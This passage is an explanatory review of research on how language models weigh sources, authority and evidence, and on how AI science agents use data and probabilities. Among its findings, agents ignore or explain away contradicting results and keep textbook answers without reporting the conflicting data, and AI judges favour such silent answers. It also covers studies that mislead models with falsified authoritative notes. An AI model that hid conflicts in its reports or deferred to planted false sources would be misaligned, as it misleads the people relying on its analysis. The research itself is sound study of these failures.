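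Ignoring the track records isn't always a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues don't assign a correct answer to these questions. The observers' notes only partly identified the binder, so a careful reasoner might stay with the trusted 10:00 record. The format also hides changes in belief that don't change the choice. Suppose everything else favours the upper cabinet by 10 to 1. If the better observer also says "upper", and we take the track records at face value, the odds rise to 70 to 1, or about 99%. If the better observer says "lower", they fall to 1.4 to 1, or 59%. A model that reasoned this way would choose the upper cabinet both times and score zero. Asking for probabilities would reveal the change in belief. This defence is easier to make for Qwen3.8-27B than for Qwen3.5-27B, which changed many of its answers when the paragraphs changed places.

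A model with near-perfect recognition can still fail to notice when two observers have equal records. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never said their records were equal, and Claude Opus 4.7 said so only 32% of the time. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol recognised equal records almost every time. In a follow-up test, Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct counts for both observers in 54.5% of cases.

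The Qwen models ran without extended thinking, while the proprietary models ran with their providers' own settings. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from reasoning, which helped models draw better conclusions in the button game. It can't explain everything, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol were both proprietary and differed by 94 points. When the researchers added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, most models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The models differed mainly when they had to weigh conflicting reports.

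### Telling a model what should count

If a model can identify the better observer but doesn't use this when answering, a reminder might be enough to make it do so. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models by adding one of four texts just before the question. The first was irrelevant filler, the second restated the relevant facts in prose, and the third listed the same facts in a ledger. The fourth combined the ledger with a general rule to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to base the answer on the order of the text. The table gives the effect of swapping the track records and the size of the order effect, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

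| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B: swap | Qwen3.5-27B: order | Qwen3.6-27B: swap | Qwen3.6-27B: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 1.7 | 65.0 | 1.4 |

Restating the facts made the track records affect the models' answers, and the rule more than doubled that effect. Putting the facts in a ledger instead of prose did not reliably change it. The two larger models apparently had the information they needed but didn't use it to choose between the answers until told to.

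The order effect was different, because meaningless filler alone cut it by more than half. Perhaps the last report has less influence when it no longer comes right before the question. Whatever the reason, an order effect measured with one layout is weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

The same additions affected the smaller Qwen3.5-9B differently. Its response to the track records never exceeded 0.6 points, and the filler roughly doubled its order effect, from 17 points to 35. The rule made it much more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate records (58 points, up from 36 with the ledger alone). Even in Qwen3.5-27B, the rule weakened the effect of event time by 12 points, even though it included an instruction to consider time. A developer who adds such a rule to a prompt needs to check what else it changes.

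### People and models judging the same material

Zhang and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show which model is closest to a human reader. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw all the comments either unlabelled or under one of four labels: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by AI with human assistance. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels.

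On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label and 2.53 when the label said AI. The average rose to 3.35 when the label said a human and 3.37 when it said a human with AI assistance. The labels did not affect people's ratings of sound comments. People also finished about three minutes sooner when the label named a human first, which is consistent with less careful checking. The models' ratings hardly changed across labels.

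People seem to have been better judges of these comments than the models were, but to have used that judgement less when they trusted the author. Averaged over all labels, people rated sound comments at 3.84, so without a label they separated sound comments from fallacies by about 1.4 points. The gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and about 0.7 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. A label naming a human author reduced people's gap to about half a point, below all three models.

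The authorship label was irrelevant to the logic of the comments, so a model did best on the test by ignoring it. The test therefore can't show whether a model would use an informative label. Nahar and colleagues also note that labels did affect models in other research, which asked for judgements of trust instead of logic. They didn't ask the models how much they trusted the commenter, although people's trust followed the same pattern as their ratings of the fallacies.

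*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested a case in which the reliability of the source does matter, the choice between two Turkish past-tense endings. Textbooks associate *-DI* with events that the speaker witnessed or is sure of, and *-mIş* with hearsay and inference. Karakaş and Şimşek gave 75 native speakers sentences with the last word missing. Some cited a dependable source, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...", and others cited a less dependable one, such as the lady next door. All of the information was second-hand, so only the trustworthiness of the source varied.

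When people used one of the two endings, they chose *-DI* 68% of the time after a trustworthy source and 52% after a doubtful one. Karakaş and Şimşek compared these people with ten models, most of them small and several trained specially on Turkish. The models completed the sentences freely, then with an instruction to use the past tense, and finally by choosing between two given words. The result often depended on the format. Orbita-v0.1 used *-DI* more after doubtful sources with free completion, but more after trustworthy sources, as people did, in the other two formats. Gemma-3-27B was the most consistent, using *-DI* more after trustworthy sources in all three formats, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

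Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models, but their multiple-choice results are less decisive. In that format, Gemma-2-9B-IT-TR chose *-DI* 60% of the time after trustworthy sources and 44% after doubtful ones, the same 16-point difference as in people. The model's difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested, but it was based on only 200 answers, compared with 3,000 trials for people. Some models also had trouble with the task. One produced no usable word in either of the open formats, and others nearly always chose the same ending. Results from models that can't reliably finish a Turkish sentence are little evidence of how models in general treat hearsay.

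News outlets offer a more familiar test, because professional raters have already judged thousands of them. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared six models' judgments with expert ratings and with the judgments of people in an experiment. Both the models and the people judged the credibility of hundreds of news sites, according to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*. The models' ratings resembled the experts', but Loru and colleagues argue that the models reached them through associations between words instead of critical reasoning.

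An earlier version of the work, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about three older models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The models classified 2,302 outlets as reliable or unreliable based on the text of their homepages. They agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets that it considers unreliable. They did worse with reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini classified a third of those as unreliable. All three models made this error much more often with right-leaning outlets than with outlets from the centre or left.

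The evidence about how the models reached these ratings comes from words each model listed, both to explain its verdict and to show what on the homepage had influenced it. The models listed "local news" and "neutral language" for reliable outlets, and "deep state" and "natural cures" for unreliable ones. A model may not know what influenced its answer, so these lists are weak evidence about its method. Anyone who had only the homepage would have to judge by its wording, because the corrections policies and editorial standards that NewsGuard's raters look at often don't appear there. The political difference is better evidence of a problem, because it shows up in the ratings themselves.

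Researchers writing in Scientific American make the stronger claim that language models can't carry out the steps a reader takes when considering a news story, such as asking whether the outlet has a history of careful reporting. GPT-6 Sol's choices in the binder scenarios followed the observers' histories every time, which counts against this as a claim about behaviour. The model may still use those histories differently from the way a person does.

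### Institutions, experts and friends

In most conversations, a model is given only a source's name or job title, without a track record. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which kinds of source 13 open-weight models prefer when nothing else distinguishes two claims. They invented people, buildings and companies, and showed each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. They measured the probability the model gave each answer, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% without sources to 70% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other answer, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

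Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, usually ranking government first. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences resemble people's, but most models slightly preferred women as sources, whereas earlier studies of people found that men received more credibility. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers in 38 of 195 comparisons significantly contradicted the preferences the models had shown when the sources' facts conflicted.

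Repetition could overturn the models' ranking of sources. The researchers gave the models a government table and a conflicting one from a social media user, then added a second copy of the user's table. Although the copy contained no new evidence, it moved the models' preference towards the user by 30 points on average, enough for all of them to favour the user over the government. Attributing the copy to a second user produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users as the source of a single table produced a shift of only 6. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text, since someone counting sources would have treated both two-user versions alike and ignored one user's repetition.

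People are also more likely to believe what they have heard before. The effect may be smaller in newer models. In the binder scenarios, repeating a report moved GPT-5.4's choices by less than 3 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 17, while GPT-6 Sol's moved by 23 in the opposite direction. Schuster and colleagues also found that training can reduce the effect. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to answer repeated evidence as it had when the evidence appeared only once, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In their tests, this cut the effect by nearly 80% and kept most of the model's original preferences between sources. An instruction not to be influenced by repetition was usually too weak on its own.

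Experts influence models even more than institutions do. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) showed four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, how groups of up to nine friends, experts or other language models had answered a yes-or-no question. Everyone in a group gave the same answer, and each kind of group was right half the time. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers.

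| Type of question | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Followed nine language models that were wrong | Sided with an expert over a language model | Sided with a friend over a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which a model changed its original answer. Models did this on about 7% of the factual questions when an expert was involved and 4% when a friend was.

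Bajaj and Tiganj call it "harmful conformity" when a model follows a group that is wrong. However, the models had no way of knowing that these experts were right only half the time. If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their agreement provides a likelihood ratio of about 2,000. Anyone who believed the prompt would have good reason to accept the experts' answer, even if they had been fairly sure of another. Conformity is more worrying on the reading questions, where the models could check the passage but still followed the experts to a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

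Bajaj and Tiganj see a parallel with how people defer to experts and yield to larger groups. But people also conform because they want to be accepted, and a model in this experiment had no such reason. The effect could come from what the model has learned about experts, or from a tendency to follow whatever the prompt emphasises.

Some evidence points to the second possibility. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether a note in the prompt could make one model abandon correct answers. The model made about 10 percentage points more errors when the note came from an authority instead of another participant, and 25 points more when it also gave a false rationale. The two authorities, a professor of the subject and the organiser of the session, differed in effect by less than two points. An assertive tone added 16 points without the rationale and 27 with it, at least as much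 as attributing the note to the professor. The experiment covered only one model and two authorities, and the kind of authority may matter more elsewhere.

A source's appearance also affects agents that do their own searching. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents adopted false claims from high-authority sources 61% of the time and from low-authority sources 46% of the time. Format made a larger difference. The agents adopted 61% of false claims presented as papers and 37.5% of those presented as social media posts. Trusting papers over posts is usually sensible, but it is easy to make a false claim look like a paper.

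How a claim reaches a model can matter more than its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a small pilot in which models committed to a reading of a medical image and then received a false finding. The most capable model deferred to the finding in 8% of cases when it arrived as tool output and in 77% when it arrived as prose attributed to a person. The weakest model deferred more than 80% of the time either way. Because the attribution and the form of delivery changed together, the pilot can't show which of them caused the difference in the most capable model.

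Models can also defer to a view because it is presented as their own. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models committed to a moral view far more often when the prompt called it their own past judgement, even though they had not originally preferred it. The effect depended on the word "your" and was much weaker in newer models. It resembles Gemma's tendency to keep an answer that was still visible.

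### When the effect of a name depends on the argument

The credibility of the sources discussed so far depended little on what they said, but readers expect a political organisation to hold certain views. Loi cites Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025), who found that four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China". In the most extreme example, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. This suggests that the attribution mattered because it didn't fit the statement, and not only because of a general distrust of Chinese sources.

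Loi first explored this idea in 26 test runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In one, Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on government debt at 0.65 out of 1. When the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the centre-left SPD, the rating fell to 0.60, with a comment that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, an argument for relaxing the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. The model treated his unexpected position as a sign that the case must be strong. An unexpected source thus counted against one argument and in favour of the other. These runs could only suggest a hypothesis, since almost all the ratings came one after another in the same conversation.

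Loi then tested it in a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, which fixed the plan in public before collecting the data. It used six short texts, two on each of three topics: American AI policy, the German debt limit and Swiss nuclear energy. The two texts on a topic took opposite sides, and both appeared under the names of paired organisations. With one exception, Loi chose pairs whose members would be expected to disagree about the topic. Five chat models and one automated evaluator, Jev, gave 2,976 usable ratings, each in a separate request. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings for the two texts on AI policy:

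| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the source depended on what the argument said. The name made a difference of 0.28 to the rating of the national security argument and almost none to that of the civil rights argument. A general preference for College Republicans can't explain this, because it would raise the ratings of both arguments by the same amount. Nor can better writing in one of the texts, which would raise that text's rating equally under both names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also produced effects of this kind larger than 0.05, Loi's benchmark for size, on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested.

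The study has no ratings without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' raised it. Loi thinks the largest effects most likely occur because an organisation is paired with an argument it wouldn't normally make. But the organisations also differ in how well known they are and how much they know about the topic, and the study didn't vary these separately. One German comparison also complicates the explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the far-right AfD and the Junge Liberale, a liberal youth organisation, differently depending on the text, even though they were supposed to be on the same side of the debt debate. Loi read the models' written evaluations for only five pairs, selected after the data were collected, and treats them as a guide to the hypothesis, not as proof of what caused the ratings.

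These results don't contradict the stable ratings that Nahar and colleagues found. A label such as "written by AI" doesn't lead a reader to expect a particular opinion about cyber security or snakes, so the argument can't go against that expectation. The models also seem to differ from the partisans in Hanel's study, who agreed more with their own side. Loyalty to one side wouldn't explain why GPT-6 Sol gave CODEPINK a slightly higher rating than College Republicans for the civil rights argument.

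Using the source isn't necessarily wrong in such a case. An unexpected author can be a reason to doubt that an attribution is genuine, or to take a claim more seriously. But the models had to rate the strength of the argument, and who wrote a text doesn't change the quality of its reasoning. Loi proposes rules for keeping these judgements separate.

### Whether models have a shared way of trusting

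Most of the models tested gave more weight to experts and institutions than to friends and strangers, much as people do. But the models differed greatly in how much this ranking affected their answers. The effect was 100 points for GPT-6 Sol and zero for Qwen3.8-27B, so an average of the two would describe neither model.

Even a single model may have no fixed level of trust. GPT-6 Sol's response to independent evidence was 0.7 points in the main set of scenarios and 42.3 points in another set, where the reports were structured differently. When a ledger of the facts and a general rule were both added to the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B went from almost ignoring track records to following them most of the time. Because models have no single way of trusting sources, a useful comparison with people has to specify the model, the cue and the task.

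Nobody has yet given Zhang and colleagues' scenarios to human readers, who may also vary widely. Until someone does, we can't say whether GPT-6 Sol, which relies completely on track records, or Claude Opus 4.7, which relies on them partly, is more like a person deciding which observer to believe.

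## How AI agents use evidence in scientific work

A chemist identifying an unknown compound may run a dozen tests, and each result should affect the current guess and the choice of the next test. AI agents now do this kind of work over dozens of steps and leave a written record. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used such records to find out what agents do with the results they collect.

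The study covered more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific areas. In some areas, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure. In others it must form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or work out a hidden circuit's wiring from resistance measurements. The agents used three models, GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, all now well behind the leading models. The best agents came close to full marks on some well-specified procedures, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the tasks that involve identifying ions or molecules.

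### Labelling each step

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of several hundred runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on. It then linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted, or a hypothesis and its revised version. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns. They counted a result as ignored evidence if it had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis.

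| Pattern found in a run | All runs | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 77% | 35% | 81% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 78% | 82% | 57% |
| A hypothesis revised after evidence refuted it | 26% | 21% | 13% | 41% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 44% | 72% | 48% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 2% | 6% | 13% |

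In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It guessed that the molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real data came from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

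That is clearly bad reasoning, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Each is the share of runs in which a pattern occurred at least once, so an agent that used eleven results and ignored a twelfth would count as having ignored evidence. Longer runs give an agent more chances to ignore a result, and Claude, which performed best, also made the most tool calls. Under the labelling instructions, every response from a tool was evidence, so even a message confirming that a file had been saved could count as ignored evidence. This may be why the rate was higher for procedures (82%) than for hypothesis-driven work (60%).

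The 26% rate of belief revision is a share of all runs, including those where no evidence went against the hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored refutations three times out of four. Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its runs and left at least one contradiction unresolved in 23%, though some runs may contain both. One passage in the study's appendix gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed table there roughly agrees with the main results.

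Three experts checked Claude's labels for 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them. Agreement would probably have been lower if the experts had labelled the runs from scratch. The labels are also based only on what an agent wrote down, so they could miss a result that the agent took into account but didn't mention.

Ríos-García and colleagues write that human practitioners would adapt their reasoning to the task, whereas the agents did not. But their main results include no human work scored in the same way, so the study can't show that agents ignore evidence more often than people do. It shows that agents fall short of an ideal investigator. People do too: most of Wason's students announced a wrong rule after looking mainly for evidence that agreed with their guess. For a fair comparison, chemists would have to do the same tasks with the same tools while thinking aloud, and researchers would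 have to label their words by the same rules. Ríos-García and colleagues also point out that working scientists have peers and reviewers who catch some of their mistakes, so testing chemists working alone would answer only part of the question.

The researchers also started agents with steps from an earlier run. In machine-learning tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to help. When agents had to identify ions or molecules, they benefited only if they received nearly all of a successful run, and late steps from a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less. This looks similar to Gemma's tendency to keep an answer that was still visible to it. But in the ion task, the inserted tests also used up some of the sample, so the agent had less left to correct the mistake.

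### Removing or reversing the data

A written record can't establish that the data determined an answer. To test whether the data determined an agent's answers, Zhang and Li changed the data and ran the same agent again in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026). They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells.

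The researchers edited the data for each question in three ways. One edit only shuffled and renamed things, so the evidence stayed the same. Another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and a third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. Before running the agents, they chose a statistic that showed which answer the data supported, and used it to confirm that every edit had worked.

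One question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 detected that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". They then reversed the evidence by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a known marker of muscle stem cells. Opus 5.5 still answered PECAM1 in all three runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to PAX7 every time.

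Zhang and Li call their main measure evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a question only if it does all of the following:

- answers correctly with the original data
- changes its answer, or says that the data can't settle the question, when the evidence is missing
- switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
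|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate when they saw only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The harmless edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

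Haiku scored highest on evidence-grounded accuracy although it was the least accurate model. It gained part of its lead by changing its answer when evidence was missing, without saying that any was missing. When the measure also required agents to say that evidence was missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. There were only 18 questions, so the ranking of the models could easily change.

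The multiple-choice format also explains some of the results. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in most of those runs they still gave the original answer because they had to choose something. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit they got for the original answer without reducing their accuracy on intact data.

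An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it can't analyse them, or because it already knows the textbook answer. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, which is about chance. With data, accuracy barely changed. The agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs instead of 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents could already analyse the data, but their knowledge of the genes had often overridden what they found. The codes may also have removed other helpful or misleading associations, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

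### When to keep an answer against the data

Prior knowledge should sometimes outweigh new evidence. In 2011, an experiment in Italy seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected a mistake, and the experimenters later found a loose cable.

Bayes' rule can justify the same response to the swapped genes. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that PECAM1, not PAX7, marks endothelial cells, and that one data file in a hundred has its labels mixed up. The reversed data are then about 99 times as likely if PAX7 is the real marker, which is 20 decibans of evidence against PECAM1. The agent started with 30 decibans in favour of PECAM1, so it should still choose PECAM1, but its confidence should drop to about 91%. As in the binder scenarios, a multiple-choice answer wouldn't show this change. The agent's answer is also easier to defend because the question asks which marker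 the original researchers used, and deleting a gene from a file doesn't change that.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology, but they point out that most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals also looked ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, and agents followed those only slightly more often (67%). However, agents that kept the original answer claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of cases, compared with 84% for agents that followed the reversal. Many of those that kept the original answer had apparently noticed a problem but didn't explain it.

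How an agent should use evidence depends on the question it was asked. If asked what a particular dataset shows, it has to answer from the dataset. If asked what is true of human tendons, it should combine the data with everything else it knows. In either case, a useful report would say that the file points to PAX7 and that the labels are probably swapped. An agent that gives the textbook answer without mentioning the conflicting data will usually be right, but it will not help find the cases where the textbook is wrong.

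Automatic grading can encourage this silence. The benchmark compares answers with a fixed key, so after a reversal, an agent that followed the data nearly nine times out of ten scored lower than one that ignored it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judges, also favored agents that ignored the data, even though both could read the analysis. When Zhang and Li told them to grade how well the evidence supported the answer, both usually favored the agents that had followed the data.

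### Forecasting the result of an experiment

Asking a model for probabilities reveals smaller changes in its beliefs. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using EDB-Bio, a collection of 96,000 biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one type of cancer cell. Others concern the genes that cancer cells need to grow, or links between genetic variants and human traits. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a direct test of the hypothesis, which the model doesn't see.

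Igoe and colleagues score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, if a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says either 50% or 90% can expect 0.25.

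Half of the hypotheses in the test were true, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse, scoring 0.288 and 0.277. Still, given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6-Sol assigned the higher probability to the true one about 74% of the time and Claude about 75%, so neither model was guessing. Their main problem was assigning probabilities that were too low overall. Claude beat the constant forecast in one of the three areas, genetic associations, where it scored 0.202.

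The models' low probabilities may have been sensible, because most such hypotheses are false outside the benchmark. Only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data show a significant effect, but Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses so that half would be true. A model that didn't know this could reasonably expect far fewer to be true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made them worse at ranking hypotheses, so a mistaken starting point doesn't explain all of their errors.

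### Overreacting to each result

The starting point matters less if we look only at how a forecast changes. Igoe and colleagues showed models the results one at a time and measured each change of belief in decibans. They then checked whether hypotheses turned out to be true more often after larger upward changes, comparing forecasts that had started from similar probabilities. Suppose a model raises its odds by 6 decibans after certain results, but the outcomes justify a rise of only 3. The slope that relates the outcomes to the changes is then 0.5. A slope of 1 means that the changes are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts. (Grether's β works the other way round: a value below 1 means underreaction.)

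A model with a slope of 0.5 that raised its estimate from 20% to 50% after a test should have raised it only to 33%. Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large. The best specially trained model had a slope of 0.89, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes between these two.

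This measure probably exaggerates the overreaction. A language model can give slightly different probabilities each time it answers, and each forecast came from a single answer. Some of the apparent changes were therefore noise, which lowers the slope. But noise can't explain all of the overreaction, because one trained version always gave the same probability for the same evidence and still had a slope of 0.41.

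People who draw poker chips from a bag usually make the opposite mistake and react too little. The study by Igoe and colleagues doesn't show whether biologists would overreact as models do. Experts helped rank the relevance of different kinds of evidence, but the results don't include forecasts by biologists. The tasks also differ, because poker chips have known odds, while a forecaster in EDB-Bio has to judge how much a result with one drug reveals about another.

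The experts' ranking gives some idea of what the models found persuasive. In the drug experiments, all of the models gave less weight than the experts did to results for other drugs that work in the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome than to measurements of the gene in question. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that either the models or the experts could be wrong about this.

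### Training on forecasts

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so developers can train models on it directly. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a reward of 1 minus the squared error of each forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.334 to 0.193, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. Another version, which outputs a number instead of writing one in words, reached 0.177. Reasoning before the forecast helped the original Qwen3 but not the trained one.

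Part of this improvement doesn't require retraining the model. Adjusting the original model's probabilities with a simple formula made them nearly as well calibrated as the retrained model's. However, fitting the formula requires a set of similar questions with known answers, and the adjustment can't improve how a model ranks hypotheses.

To find out whether the training would carry over, the researchers trained the number-giving version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. These are its Brier scores on the area left out, where a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.250:

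| Area left out | Original Qwen3 | Trained on the other two areas | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other areas always helped, but in two of the three cases the model still did no better than always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues separated calibration from the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. In a new area, the model kept 58% to 86% of its gain in calibration but almost none of its gain in that ability.

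Even the improvement in calibration may not extend to other fields. Half of the hypotheses in every area were true, which Igoe and colleagues note may explain the result. A model could learn this rate from two areas and make better forecasts in the third without understanding any of the evidence there. In a field where only one hypothesis in ten is true, assuming the same rate would make its forecasts worse.

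Good forecasts can also help an agent decide which experiment to run. Igoe and colleagues hid the results of 16 experiments and let different systems choose which to reveal first. A program that used the trained model to calculate the expected information from each experiment gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best leading model did when asked to choose. When asked to choose directly, the trained model did no better than the others, so it had learned to give better probabilities but not to use them in planning. The size of the program's advantage is uncertain because the researchers measured information by how much the trained model's own beliefs changed, and the program chose experiments to change those beliefs. When they measured belief in the correct conclusion instead, the program did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5.

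### Making an agent record its beliefs

Developers can also change the scaffold, the program around a model that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that this will help much. In their analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. However, they compared only two simple scaffolds, and neither required the agent to track its hypotheses.

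*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, under which an AI agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register with a probability that it is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason. The program won't let it call a hypothesis supported until the probability reaches 80%, or refuted until it falls to 20%. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it adds the hypothesis to a list of inactive ones, again with a reason.

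Takahara and Mizoguchi used the protocol to study which crystal structures a simulation program favours for different compounds, and why. In one case, GPT-5.5 assigned a 50% probability to a plausible explanation based on the electrons of certain metal atoms, then lowered it to 14% after running tests. It assigned 58% to a modified version, lowered that to 18%, and turned to a different kind of explanation. The register records this history, which readers would have to reconstruct from an ordinary log.

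The researchers compared an agent using the protocol with one that used the same model but planned its work in the usual way, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of the counted steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because the planning agent had no tool for recording beliefs. It may have changed its mind without stating a new probability. The comparison also covered only how the two agents worked, not whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

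A complete record doesn't guarantee that the probabilities in it are reasonable. In one entry, a hypothesis fell from 35% to 16%, which amounts to 4.5 decibans of evidence against it, but nothing in the protocol checked whether the result justified that much weight. The agent chooses the number and also certifies that its own calculations are trustworthy. Every hypothesis that started above 70% was eventually supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have been good at recognising strong hypotheses, or it may have been lenient towards the ones it favoured. They suggest that a separate agent could review the evidence.

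How well the protocol works also depends on the model that uses it. GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4 mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

### Correct proofs from unreliable reasoning

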